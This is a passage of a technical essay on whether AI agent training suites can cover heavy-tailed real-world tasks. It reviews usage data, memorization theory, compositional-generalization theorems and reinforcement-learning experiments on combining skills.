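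For comparison, if 3,000 tasks followed Zipf's law with a = 1, the ten most common would account for 34 percent of use. Real use was spread at least that evenly, so a suite limited to the most popular tasks would miss most of it. But much of this use was ordinary conversation, not agent sessions. The catalogue has fewer than 19,000 tasks, and a developer could in principle build an environment for each. A long tail of this kind therefore does not by itself make coverage impossible.

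Data on agents look more concentrated. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that software engineering accounted for nearly half, while no other field exceeded a few percent. The analysis left out the rarest uses because it excluded clusters with too few calls or customers. It also examined calls one at a time, so it can't show which ones occurred together. Turn lengths do have a long tail, however. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while one in a thousand lasted more than roughly 42 minutes.

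The data in *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) come closer to the pattern of common parts in rare combinations. They cover 363,624 tasks that developers gave to GitHub's cloud agents, almost all of them to Copilot. File operations and shell commands made up 77 percent of the tool calls. But the tasks came from 40,565 code repositories, an average of nine tasks each, so a suite with 2,000 repositories would cover at most 5 percent of them. The agents mostly use the same few tools, but on code they probably did not encounter in training.

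Shi and colleagues labelled sessions on six dimensions, including the type of task, the technical field and the user's role. They then selected 300 sessions whose proportions closely matched real coding traffic on every dimension, with a distance of at most 0.023 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Their procedure matched each dimension separately and did not try to sample every combination of labels. With only ten values per dimension, there are a million combinations, and 300 sessions can include at most 300 of them. A suite can therefore look representative in every published breakdown and still lack most combinations that users bring. Also, 52 percent of all 20,000 sessions received no task-type label. Some of these combined several aims or followed specialized workflows, but an unlabelled session is not necessarily a rare one.

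Slinko and colleagues also recorded the order of requests. A third of the 4,782 JetBrains sessions had at least three user messages, and people often switched between types of request. The study's 16 types allow 4,096 sequences of three messages and 4.3 billion of eight. Long sessions in three public datasets had visibly different mixes of requests and transitions, so frequencies from one product are a poor guide to those in another.

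These measurements show a long tail of task types and wide variation in codebases and task length. They do not establish a heavy tail over full contexts, because each describes a single factor or, at most, a sequence of request types. It is reasonable to infer that combinations of factors have a heavier tail than single factors, but these figures are not enough to estimate that tail's exponent.

The answer depends partly on what counts as the same context. If a developer distinguishes sessions by their exact files and wording, almost every session is unique, and the Good-Turing estimate of the unseen mass is close to 100 percent. If the developer uses only Slinko and colleagues' 16 request types, the estimate is almost zero. The useful classification lies in between and keeps only the differences that affect the agent's behaviour, as testers do when they group factor values. Researchers could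 make this calculation with public collections such as AgentLogs and Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues' *SWE-chat* (2026), which has almost 18,000 sessions, but they would first have to choose the classification.

Some differences matter little. Slinko and colleagues revealed each of 700 benchmark tasks over several messages instead of all at once. The agents' work cost about twice as much, but there was no stable change in how many tasks they solved. The researchers ran each condition only three times, so they could have missed a small effect. Still, counting the two ways of asking as different contexts would have exaggerated the gap in what those agents could do.

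### Learning from a single example

A random sample from a heavy-tailed distribution contains many kinds of case exactly once. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Feldman proposes that a good learner memorizes these cases, because the main obstacle to accuracy is a shortage of data on rare and atypical cases rather than errors in the labels. A learner memorizes an example if it gets that example right after training on the full data but probably would not have done so without that example in the data.

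Suppose a support agent's training includes one refund split between a gift card and store credit. The case might be a fluke that will never recur, or it might be a kind that occurs once in a few thousand sessions. The learner can't tell which from one example. Memorizing a fluke does little harm, but ignoring a real kind causes errors each time it returns. A heavy tail contains many such kinds, so a learner that ignored them all would be noticeably less accurate than the best achievable.

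Under the power law above, with a = 1.2 and 2,000 random samples, about 620 kinds appear exactly once, and together they account for about 5 percent of future cases. Memorization can help with those cases, but it doesn't directly help with the 31 percent of future cases whose kinds never appeared. Feldman's result therefore gives developers a reason to include rare cases in a suite, but it doesn't show that the suite will prepare an agent for the cases it lacks.

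The theory also depends on conditions that agent training may not meet. It concerns classification, where each case has one correct label, and assumes that training and test cases come from the same distribution. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) explains that the argument applies most strongly to a rare case that shares no pattern with any other, and that it is unclear how far the result extends to more typical data. A strange refund usually shares something with ordinary ones, and an agent that recognized the similarity might not need to memorize the strange refund.

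Memorization also carries a risk. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on the subject, points out that a learner can't tell a useful rare example from a mislabelled one during training. If only one environment includes a split refund, and a faulty checker rewards the wrong decision there, the agent may learn that decision as firmly as it would the right one.

Feldman's account treats the rare case as a whole. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends it by proposing that a memorized example might also supply a part that the learner can use elsewhere. An agent that had seen a gift card in only one refund could handle one in an exchange or a warranty claim, if it had learned the gift card as a separate part and not just the whole refund routine.

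## Can training on a few combinations teach all the rest?

For idealized tasks, one can calculate how much practice an agent that learns parts separately needs before it can handle every combination of them. In *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider tasks with T steps, each applying one of D possible operations. A task is defined by the operation chosen for each step, so there are D^T possible tasks.

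They prove that a learner can master the whole family after training on

n = D ln(100DT)

tasks, provided that somebody picks those tasks at random and every task is equally likely. The learner must also receive a very large number of worked examples of each training task, and some worked examples of any new task that it has to perform. It then identifies all of the new task's operations with a probability of at least 98 percent.

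Suppose a support agent's tasks have five steps, with 50 possible operations at each. There are 50^5 = 312.5 million possible tasks, but the formula gives 50 × ln(25,000) ≈ 506.3, so 507 random tasks are enough. With ten steps, there are almost 10^17 possible tasks, but the number needed rises only to 541.

The learner also needs only a modest number of worked examples of the new task, 2 ln(100Tn)/c², where c is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how easily the results of two operations can be told apart. With c = 1/2 and the figures above, that is about 100 examples.

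### Why so few tasks are enough

The proof uses the coupon collector's problem. If every cereal box contains one of 50 cards at random, a collector needs 225 boxes on average to complete the set. A training task is like a box with five cards, one from each of five different sets of 50. The learner has to collect all 250 cards, which is far easier than collecting every possible combination of five.

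The chance that n random tasks all lack a particular operation at a particular step is (1 − 1/D)^n, which is less than e^(−n/D). There are DT such pairs of operation and step, so the chance that any of them is missing is below

DT × e^(−n/D).

Setting this to 0.01 and solving for n gives the formula in the theorem. In the example, the chance of missing a given operation at a given step is 0.98^507, or about one in 28,000, so the chance of missing any of the 250 pairs is less than 1 percent. The theorem allows another 1 percent for mistakes in identifying the new task.

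The learner identifies a new task from worked examples, one step at a time. It compares 50 candidates for each of the five steps, or 250 in total, instead of all 312.5 million combinations. This is possible only because the examples show the result after every step.

The theorem shows that some learner can do this. The learner in the proof is a statistical procedure that has built into it the assumption that tasks consist of T separate steps. Experiments are needed to show whether a neural network would learn the same structure.

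### Experiments with step-by-step examples

Abedsoltan and colleagues tested the idea on parity puzzles. Each puzzle is a string of 15 digits, each 0 or 1. The answer is 1 if a secret selection of positions contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Each secret selection counts as a different task. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on sequences of about 40 solved puzzles, with the same secret selection throughout each sequence. The solutions included the running result after each secret position.

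With seven secret positions, there are 6,435 tasks, and training on 122 of them was enough for accuracy above 95 percent on unseen tasks. With three secret positions, there are only 455 tasks, but the model needed about the same number of training tasks as with seven, as the theorem predicts. A simple classifier that read the network's internal activity identified which secret position the model was using at each step with 91 to 100 percent accuracy. This suggests that the model had learned the parts separately and was not matching whole tasks.

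Models trained only on final answers did much worse. In a smaller version with 45 tasks, their accuracy on new tasks stayed only slightly above chance, no matter how many of the other tasks they trained on. If the model has to reach the answer in one step, each secret selection is in effect a single operation unrelated to the rest, so T is 1, D is the number of tasks, and there are no shared parts to learn. But some of the failure had a simpler cause, which is that as the number of tasks rose, answer-only models also struggled with new strings for tasks they had trained on.

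*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) explains why answer-only models sometimes appear to do better than this. Its tasks chain together functions such as sorting the letters in a string, extracting the vowels and finding the most frequent letter. For many strings, applying these three functions in several different orders gives the same output. A test sequence can therefore be absent from the training data but compute the same function as a sequence that was included. Accuracy was close to zero when none of the test sequences had such an equivalent in training, and roughly 80 percent when all of them did.

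They found a similar effect when the language model Llama3-8B predicted the output of short programs. Its accuracy improved substantially when its extra training included other programs that computed the same functions as the test programs, and only slightly otherwise. A model may therefore score well on new combinations because they are more like its training data than they appear.

Models trained on step-by-step examples were almost perfect on new sequences of the same length, even when no two sequences computed the same function. When the length changed, they did well only on sequences close to the training length.

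An agent's work partly resembles the step-by-step case, because the agent acts, reads the result and acts again. In the parity experiment, however, every training example showed the correct result of every step. An environment that scores only the outcome shows the agent what each tool call returned, but not whether it was the right call.

### Longer tasks

Abedsoltan and colleagues also trained models to translate a word through a chain of languages, for example from "butterfly" to "papillon" to "Schmetterling". Training on a few hundred chains was enough for a model to handle a family of about a million chains. But the number of training chains needed grew in proportion to their length, whereas the theorem predicts logarithmic growth.

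The researchers suggest that small errors accumulated along the chain. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming unlimited examples of each training task, so the learner knows every operation perfectly. A real learner that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes 90 percent of ten-step tasks but only 37 percent of hundred-step tasks. To complete 90 percent of the hundred-step tasks, it would have to get about 99.9 percent of steps right.

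Linear growth is still far slower than the growth in combinations, since with four languages each additional step multiplies the number of chains by four. But the difference between logarithmic and linear growth matters for agents, because their tasks may run to hundreds of steps. Going from five steps to 500 would raise the number of tasks required in the support example from 507 to 737 under the theorem, but to about 50,000 under linear growth.

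### Ordinary networks and very large families

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, use a broader definition that does not require tasks to be sequences of steps. A compositional task family has M parts, and each task uses at most K of them. A rule of combination turns any permitted selection of parts into a task. The rule has to meet two conditions:

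- Different selections must produce different tasks.
- The shortest computer program that carries out the rule must grow more slowly than exponentially as K increases.

The condition on program length excludes families where each combination has its own unrelated behaviour. If a shop decides refunds by applying each clause of a policy in turn, a short program can do the same for any number of clauses. If the shop instead made an arbitrary decision for every combination of product, payment method and customer, the program would have to list every combination with its decision, and nobody could work out a missing entry from the others.

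Redhardt and colleagues then study a large class of such families, in which each part is a set of weights for a small neural network and each task adds several sets together. They prove that an ordinary network can approximate the whole family to within an error ε using a number of neurons proportional to 1/√ε + M, where M is the number of parts. Going from 16 parts to 32 at most doubles the neurons needed, while the number of ways to choose six parts rises from 8,008 to 906,192. Memorizing each combination would take far more neurons than learning the parts and the rule.

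Training might not find a compact solution even if one exists, so the researchers also trained networks and withheld up to 99.9 percent of the tasks. Performance on the withheld tasks improved as the families grew and as the networks got larger, even though a larger network has more room to memorize. The result held whether the network received a list of the parts, a description in words or a set of examples, although some formats required larger networks. In a grid world where agents had to act on combinations of preferences, accuracy on withheld combinations reached 92 percent.

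The percentage of tasks withheld can make these results sound more extreme than they are. In a family of a million tasks, withholding 99.9 percent still leaves 1,000 for training. The more informative finding is that the number of training tasks needed grew much more slowly than the family did.

This work leaves open when training is guaranteed to find the compact solution. Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, give a reason for doubt. In their simplified mathematical model, an ordinary network needs exponentially more examples as the input gains dimensions, while a network whose modules match the structure of the task does not. They add that building modules into a network is not enough in practice, because training may not match them to the parts of the task. The two results are compatible because Redhardt and colleagues count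 distinct tasks and draw fresh data for each throughout training, whereas Boopathy and colleagues count individual examples. A suite might therefore contain enough different tasks but still give the agent too little practice at each.

### Which combinations have to appear

The theorem requires every operation to appear at every step, but not every pair of operations to appear together. Abedsoltan and colleagues tested whether real networks behave the same way, using parity puzzles with ten positions, three of them secret, which gives 120 tasks. They first removed the eight tasks in which positions 4 and 6 are both secret. After training on the rest, the model scored 96.2 percent on those eight.

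They then removed the 20 tasks in which position 5 is the second of the three secret positions. The model had trained on the other 100 tasks, including many where position 5 came first or third, yet it scored 45.6 percent on the missing ones, no better than guessing. Training on 83 percent of this family taught the model less about the rest than training on 2 percent of the larger family had. An agent would have a comparable gap in its training if it had only ever used a tool at the start of a task. Pruthi and colleagues found a milder form of this weakness, in which accuracy fell steadily as the typical positions of functions in the test moved away from those in training, even for models that worked step by step.

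Another kind of gap arises when parts form separate groups. Suppose the time a job takes is the sum of a tool's share and a codebase's share. In training, tool A appears only with codebase 1, where jobs take 10 minutes, and tool B only with codebase 2, where they take 20. The table shows two ways to explain these times:

| | Tool A | Codebase 1 | Tool B | Codebase 2 | Prediction for tool A with codebase 2 |
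|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation 1 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 8 | 12 minutes |
| Explanation 2 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 15 | 23 minutes |

Both explanations fit the training data perfectly, so a learner has no basis for choosing between them. A single job with tool A and codebase 2 would resolve this. If it takes 12 minutes, tool B with codebase 1 must take 10 + 20 − 12 = 18 minutes.

Redhardt and colleagues call training data connected when every group of parts sometimes appears with parts outside it. For the families they study, they show that if the data are disconnected, two different sets of parts can produce identical training data, so no learner is guaranteed to generalize. In their experiments, performance fell when the data were disconnected or left out a part altogether. An environment suite could easily be disconnected. For example, payment tools might appear only in shop environments and code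 editors only in software environments. An agent might master both kinds of environment and still be unprepared to fix a bug in a payment system.

Even connected data that include every part may not be enough for a real network. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, which makes 64 possible tasks. After training on four tasks that together included each object, container and button once, the robot succeeded in only 0.4 percent of attempts at the other tasks. After training on 16 tasks chosen to include every object-container, object-button and container-button pair, it succeeded in 78.2 percent of attempts at new tasks, nearly the same as the 78.6 percent it achieved after training on all 64. The 16 tasks form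 a covering array of the kind software testers use.

Wang and colleagues also gave the robot that had trained on four tasks one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks. Its success rate on tasks outside the original four rose from 0.4 to 54.7 percent. The same demonstrations helped an untrained robot much less. The first robot seems to have already learned to grasp, place and press, but not how to choose among those skills when familiar instructions came in a new combination. Language models may have a similar difficulty. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), fine-tuning on single-step examples alone gave at most 2.2 percent success on two-step tasks.

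### Variety and quantity

More training data does not help much if it repeats the same combinations. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image classifiers to recognize two properties at once, such as colour and shape. When each property had three values and the training set included only three of the nine combinations, the classifiers were 60 to 80 percent less accurate on new combinations than on familiar ones, even with up to four times as many images. Training on more combinations did improve accuracy.

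In some networks, the internal representation of a red square is close to the sum of a vector for red and a vector for square. Uselis and colleagues prove that if the representation is exactly this sum, and the vectors are sufficiently independent, two training combinations per value are enough to classify all the others correctly. With ten colours and ten shapes, that means 20 combinations out of 100.

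However, the networks acquired this additive structure only after training on most of the combinations. Networks trained on fewer than 10 percent of them relied on misleading features and performed at chance on new combinations. Training on 25 to 75 percent raised accuracy to between 60 and 80 percent, and accuracy exceeded 90 percent on most data sets only with more than 75 percent. A network trained from scratch may therefore need many combinations before it represents the parts separately, although one that already does so can learn from very few.

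This looks much less favourable to the counter-claim than the results of Redhardt and colleagues, whose networks needed training on only a small fraction of the tasks. Two differences probably account for much of the gap. Uselis and colleagues used small grids of two properties, where even three quarters of the combinations is a modest number. Their classifiers also had to find the parts in raw pixels, while Redhardt and colleagues gave their networks a description that fully determined which parts each task used.

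Earlier training on other data can supply some of the missing structure. Uselis and colleagues tested large vision models pretrained on big image collections, and all of them handled new combinations better than a network trained from scratch. But the models' representations were only partly additive, and the models still improved as the variety of combinations increased. An agent built on a language model also starts with knowledge of many parts, so the experiments on small networks may overstate how many combinations it needs.

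The number of tasks in a training suite is a poor guide to its value, because variety matters too. An agent may learn less about handling new combinations from a thousand refund tasks in one simulated shop than from a hundred tasks that vary the tools, goals and order of steps.

### The rarest part sets the budget

The theorem assumes that every operation is equally common. In practice, parts vary greatly in frequency, like the contexts in a heavy-tailed distribution. If a part occurs in one task in 1,000, the probability that 500 random tasks all lack it is

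0.999^500 ≈ 0.61.

So a suite of about the size the theorem gives for 50 equally common operations would probably omit this part. The table shows how quickly the required size grows as a part becomes rarer.

| Frequency of the part | Chance that 500 random tasks omit it | Tasks for a 99% chance of including it | Tasks for 20 appearances on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 0.004% | 228 | 1,000 |
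| 1 in 100 | 0.7% | 459 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% | 4,603 | 20,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 46,050 | 200,000 |

When frequencies are unequal, the D in front of the theorem's logarithm becomes 1/p, where p is the frequency of the rarest operation at any step. The D inside the logarithm stays, because it counts the operations. In the support example, still with 50 operations and five steps, the number of tasks that guarantees success rises from 507 to 10,127 if the rarest operation has a frequency of 1/1,000. If the other 49 operations at that step are equally common, each appears about 200 times in the tasks needed to cover the rare one.

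Including a part once may not be enough either. Redhardt and colleagues found that making a few parts especially common did no harm, but that performance dropped noticeably when a few parts were rare. They suggest that a network can memorize the handful of tasks in which a rare part occurs and never learn the part in a form it can use elsewhere. The last column of the table is therefore closer to what a developer would need, although 20 appearances is an arbitrary target.

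These figures apply to random sampling. A developer who knows that a tool is rare can write 20 tasks that use it instead of waiting for it to turn up. Skewed frequencies are the biggest problem when nobody has identified the rare parts in advance.

### Where agents' work departs from the theory

All of these results assume a fixed set of parts. Redhardt and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which training sets would be sufficient, because the process behind real-world data is mostly unknown. The number of tasks required depends heavily on what counts as a part. The AgentMercury suite has 842 tools and 43,300 tasks. If the tools were the only parts, each equally likely at every step of a ten-step task, the theorem would require about 11,500 random tasks, and the suite would be more than large enough. But a database search can serve many purposes, and an agent that can look up an order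 may not be able to write a complicated query. With 50,000 distinct operations at each of ten steps, the theorem would require almost 890,000 tasks.

The theorem's guarantee also doesn't cover operations that were absent from training, such as a call to a new tool. But if the tool's documentation is complete and its inputs and results are ordinary, using it may be a new combination of familiar parts, such as reading instructions, filling in fields and checking the output.

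A second assumption is that parts combine in the same way everywhere. In an example from *Learning by Analogy* (2025), a model that has never encountered a peacock eating rice can produce this combination only if it has learned the interaction from another case, such as a chicken eating rice. The paper proves that such transfer is easier when each part interacts with few others. The assumption fails if, for example, a shop refunds gift card purchases and sale items, but allows only an exchange when a customer buys a sale item with a gift card. An agent that has mastered both kinds of refund cannot deduce this exception and has to find it in the shop's policy.

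Wang and colleagues tested a dependence of this kind with a robot that had to put two objects into different containers. Its instructions named only the second container, so the right place for the first object depended on an instruction for a later step. When the 12 training tasks included more pairs of first object and second container, the robot succeeded more often on new tasks and broke the rule less often. A version of the robot that received only the instruction for its current step lacked the information to learn the rule. So when parts depend on each other, the training tasks have to include the relevant pairs, and the agent has to take the whole task into account.

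The results also assume that the learner knows which task to perform. In the support example, the theorem assumes that the learner gets about 100 worked examples of each new task, with the result of every step. Redhardt and colleagues show that a description in words can replace these examples, but their descriptions named every part of the task. They note that real instructions may be ambiguous or incomplete. A user who writes "sort out this customer's complaint" has not said whether the agent should offer a refund, an exchange or an apology, and probably has not mentioned which records it may open.

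An agent might be able to carry out each of these options perfectly and still choose the wrong one, because it can be skilled at combining parts without knowing what the user wants. It has to infer that from other evidence, such as the shop's policy or the user's earlier requests, or ask the user.

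## Do language models combine skills that they learned separately?

In the theorem about D^T tasks, every training task is a combination of operations. Developers would save effort if an agent could practise operations one at a time and combine them later. Environments for single operations are easier to build and score, and a suite would need to cover every tool but not every workflow. Researchers have tested whether language models can learn this way, mostly on small puzzles whose answers a program can check.

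*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. Its tasks involve data structures, which are standard ways of organizing data in a program, such as lists and search trees. An atomic task is a single operation, such as inserting 4 at position 2 (counting from zero) in the list [1, 2, 3], which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A compound task consists of several operations in a row, each applied to the result of the one before. For example, the model might have to insert that 4, delete the number at position 0 and then insert 5 at position 1, which takes the list from [1, 2, 3] to [1, 2, 4, 3], then [2, 4, 3], then [2, 5, 4, 3].

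One copy of the model practised only atomic tasks, and another practised only compound tasks. Both trained by reinforcement learning for the same number of steps, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

### Three levels of composition

The compound tasks come in three levels:

- **Repeating one skill.** The model performs a series of insertions.
- **Switching skills.** Insertions and deletions alternate at random, so the model often has to apply one skill to the result of the other.
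- **Merging branches.** The model repeatedly splits a list in half, works on the halves separately and then combines the results. It needs results that it wrote down many steps earlier, and not only the latest one.

He and colleagues mainly used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has about 4 billion weights. They trained it on problems of length 5 to 10 and tested it on lengths up to 30. At the first level, atomic training improved single insertions but helped only slightly with a series of them, while compound training improved both. At the second level, atomic training gave little or no improvement on mixed sequences, while compound training clearly improved them. Compound training also helped with single operations about as much as training on those alone. Two other models, OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, showed the same pattern at the second level.

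The difference was largest at the third level. All versions of the model performed the single operations almost perfectly, but on whole tasks the accuracy of the version with atomic training fell to nearly zero as the lists grew longer. Compound training worked much better, although accuracy still dropped sharply with length.

He et al. conclude that merging is a harder obstacle than length or switching. But their design doesn't fully separate these three obstacles. A list of 30 numbers takes 30 operations in the chain tasks, while building the tree for it takes 147 operations, including splits and merges. Some of the drop may therefore reflect longer tasks.

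The models also got unequal amounts of practice, even though they trained for the same number of steps. If a compound task has seven or eight operations on average, the second model practised the operations seven or eight times as often as the first. This could explain part of the difference at the first two levels, but it is less convincing at the third, where performance on single operations was already close to perfect.

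Compound training still helped when the search trees were more lopsided than in training, or when graphs had more or fewer connections. But it helped only modestly with tasks that required an operation the model had not practised, such as dividing points in two dimensions after training on numbers in one. Models that learned to imitate worked solutions did well on problems as long as those in training but much worse on longer ones, where models trained with reinforcement learning held up better.

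### From single-step errors to failed tasks

He and colleagues also prove how badly an agent can do on composed tasks when its error rate on single operations is low. Call an operation together with its input a situation, and let

- q(s) be the share of single-operation practice that consists of situation s,
- v(s) be the average number of times that a composed task presents s, as long as the agent has made no mistake,
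- e(s) be the chance that the agent makes a mistake in s.

The agent's average error on single operations is ε = Σ q(s) e(s). The argument then has three steps.

1. A composed task can fail only if the agent makes a first mistake somewhere. The chance of failure is therefore at most the sum, over all steps, of the chance of a mistake at that step after a faultless start.
2. Grouping the steps by situation turns this sum into Σ v(s) e(s).
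3. Let C, the coverage factor, be the largest value of v(s)/q(s). Then v(s) is never more than C × q(s), so the sum is at most C × Σ q(s) e(s).

This gives

P(failure) ≤ C × ε.

A higher coverage factor means worse coverage. The factor is always at least T, the number of steps. Each step presents one situation, so the v(s) add up to T, while the q(s) add up to 1. If every v(s) were smaller than T × q(s), the v(s) would add up to less than T, so at least one v(s) must be at least T × q(s).

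Suppose a support agent makes mistakes in 0.1 percent of single operations, and a task has 200 steps. If practice contains each situation in the same proportion as the task does, C is 200 and the chance of failure is at most 200 × 0.001 = 20 percent. If mistakes were independent and equally likely at every step, the chance would be 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18 percent.

Now suppose that refunds on an order that another tool has just changed make up 1 percent of the steps but only 0.1 percent of practice. A 200-step task contains two of them on average, so C is at least 2/0.001 = 2,000. The bound is then 200 percent, which rules nothing out. The agent could be getting all of these refunds wrong and everything else right. It would still get 99.9 percent of practice cases right, but if each step had a 1 percent chance of being such a refund, it would fail about 87 percent of the tasks.

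The bound is a worst-case guarantee, not a prediction. An agent whose mistakes were spread evenly over all situations would complete about 82 percent of the tasks, even though the bound is uninformative. A developer who knows only the average error can't tell this agent from the worst-case one.

The guarantee also rests on two assumptions that agents often violate. The first is that practice includes every situation that can arise in the task. When two branches of a task are ready at once, the agent has to choose which to work on, but practice on single operations doesn't include that choice, so even perfect practice scores wouldn't guarantee success on the whole task. The second is that the chance of a mistake depends only on the operation and its input, not on how long the agent has been working.

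Success on composed tasks gives a much simpler guarantee about single operations. If a mistake at the first step always ruins the task, an agent that fails 5 percent of composed tasks makes mistakes in at most 5 percent of first steps, however many steps the tasks have. This guarantee covers only situations that occur at the start of a task, and it is weaker if some of those situations are more common in practice than at the start of tasks.

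### A small test with tool calls

To test whether the pattern extends to tools, He and colleagues used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which a model turns a user's request into correctly written function calls. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 300 requests that each needed a single call, and another on 300 requests that each needed several, such as looking up the weather in several cities. On 300 test requests, the first copy did poorly when a request needed several calls, while the second did well on both kinds of request.

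This is weak evidence about agents. The model writes all its calls at once and never sees a result, so no call depends on the outcome of an earlier one. A model rewarded only for single calls may also have learned to stop after one, which would not mean that it can't combine skills. The researchers describe the test as preliminary.

### Results that seem to conflict

Some other studies report far better results. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that language models learn new skills in reinforcement learning by composing old ones. But Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *OMEGA* that models trained in separate mathematical skills had trouble combining them.

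Yuan and colleagues used functions that transform strings of letters. If g reverses a string and f doubles its last letter, then f(g("cat")) is "tacc". The data sets published with *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* contain 500,000 training problems with one function, 500,000 with two nested functions, and a test set of problems with eight. Models that learned to compose skills on one kind of task could then do so on another, without reinforcement learning on composed problems of the second kind. Yuan and colleagues report that this transfer occurred only if the model already had the basic skills of the second task, and that training the model to predict the next token on the same data did not produce it.

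OMEGA has 40 generators of competition-style mathematics problems, and its composed tests require a model to combine skills that it has practised only separately. In one example, the model is trained to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and the real roots of a polynomial. It is then tested on finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen models and found clear gains on harder versions of familiar problems but limited gains on composed problems.

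The OMEGA test is harder than nesting functions because it was designed to exclude problems that a model can solve by applying one skill after another. In the example, the answer is x² + 1, which has no real roots, so a model could not find it by looking only for real roots. The model has to recognize that the idea of a common divisor also applies to polynomials, which no training problem showed.

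The more important difference is in the training. The models in OMEGA and He and colleagues' atomic version practised only the individual skills. Yuan and colleagues also trained on problems in which one function acted on the output of another.

### Training that includes some combinations

Two further studies support this explanation. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers using the four arithmetic operations to reach a target. For example, 4, 3, 2 and 2 can make 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. The training puzzles had three or four numbers, so each solution already combined two or three operations.

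The researchers removed every training puzzle built on the pattern A/B + C, including its four-number extensions. A model with 1.5 billion weights still learned to solve puzzles with these patterns. Models of three sizes also solved 68 to 75 percent of puzzles with five numbers and 41 to 45 percent of those with six, counting a puzzle as solved if at least one of 32 attempts was correct. That is a generous measure, and the models became reliable at using a new pattern well after they first produced it.

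Some combinations remained harder than others of the same size. The smallest model was right 88 percent of the time when its answer divided one pair of numbers by another, but only 61 percent of the time when its answer divided a single number by an expression containing the other three, as in A/(B − C/D). Park and colleagues suggest that the model has to commit to the division before working out what follows. An agent may face the same difficulty when the right first step depends on a complicated later one.

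*Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) combined existing mathematics problems. In its example, the first problem asks for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, which is 7. The second is an algebra problem in which Y replaces the number 1. A connecting sentence states that Y is 6 less than the answer to the first problem, so a model has to solve the first to know what the second one is.

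The researchers originally chained problems together because they were short of useful ones. After about 50 training steps, a model with 4 billion weights solved more than half of the 12,000 original problems on every attempt, and a model learns nothing more from problems it always solves. Chaining them made them difficult again. With the same number of training problems, chaining raised average accuracy on six tests from 28.1 to 30.3 percent for this model, and from 29.2 to 40.7 percent for one with 30 billion weights. These tests consist of ordinary problems, so training on chained problems also improved performance on unchained ones.

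Training on pairs also raised accuracy on chains of three problems, from 40 to 69 percent for the smallest model and from 58 to 78 percent for the largest. The dependence between the problems was essential. When the researchers put the same two problems side by side, the smallest model scored 24.8 percent on the six tests, worse than it did after training on single problems. When they gave it the first answer, it scored 28.0 percent, no better than with single problems.

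Xu and colleagues found that a model trained on single problems with ordinary reinforcement learning scored 6.6 percentage points higher on composed problems than its predecessor. But an ordinary mathematics problem already takes several steps, so this was not training on parts alone in He and colleagues' sense.

### Why practice with combinations sometimes fails

Including combinations in reinforcement learning helps only if the model occasionally solves one. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions about invented people. The two skills were recalling facts from training and using facts supplied with the question, and a composed question required both. For example, to give the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's new chief editor, the model had to find the editor's name in the text, then remember who the partner was and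 what the partner did. The table shows accuracy on composed questions after the model had learned by imitating worked answers.

| Training | Familiar chains of relations | New chains of familiar relations | Chains with an unfamiliar relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two skills separately | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| Composed questions | 90% | 76% | 18% |

In the first row, a model that had learned both skills still failed most questions that needed them together, which agrees with He and colleagues' result. The second model handled most new combinations but did badly with relations it had never practised, which are new parts rather than just new combinations of familiar ones.

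The researchers then gave both kinds of model reinforcement learning on composed questions. With 12,800 of these questions, about 7 percent of the total, the model that had learned the skills separately nearly doubled its accuracy on all three kinds of test. Models that had learned only one of the skills improved much less, and those that had started with a small share of the composed questions barely improved. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a model should learn the parts first and then practise combining them.

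*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* reports a failure of this recipe. Its models wrote short programs that transform grids of coloured squares, in a language of 119 functions that the model could not use before training. After training on single-function examples, the model failed all 500 two-function tasks, with 512 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning on tasks that combined functions, its success rate was still 1 percent or less, even with 64 attempts.

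The two starting points explain much of this difference. A model that answers a quarter of the composed questions correctly will usually have both successes and failures in a group of attempts, so training can reinforce the successes. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts will have a success in fewer than one in 150 groups of 64 attempts. In all the other groups, every attempt earns the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them.

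A higher starting point was not always enough. When the grid model had first learned from 100 two-function examples, reinforcement learning raised its success rate within 64 attempts by only about two percentage points, and the gain disappeared at 512 attempts per task. The model had become more likely to find solutions that it could already find with enough attempts. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, however, a clear gap remained at 512 attempts.

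One possible reason is that Cheng and colleagues' questions used ordinary relations such as "spouse", which the model knew from its original training on text, while the grid language was new to the model. If so, the results would be more encouraging for agents that use common tools than for agents that use specialized ones. But the two experiments differed in many other ways, and neither tested this explanation directly.

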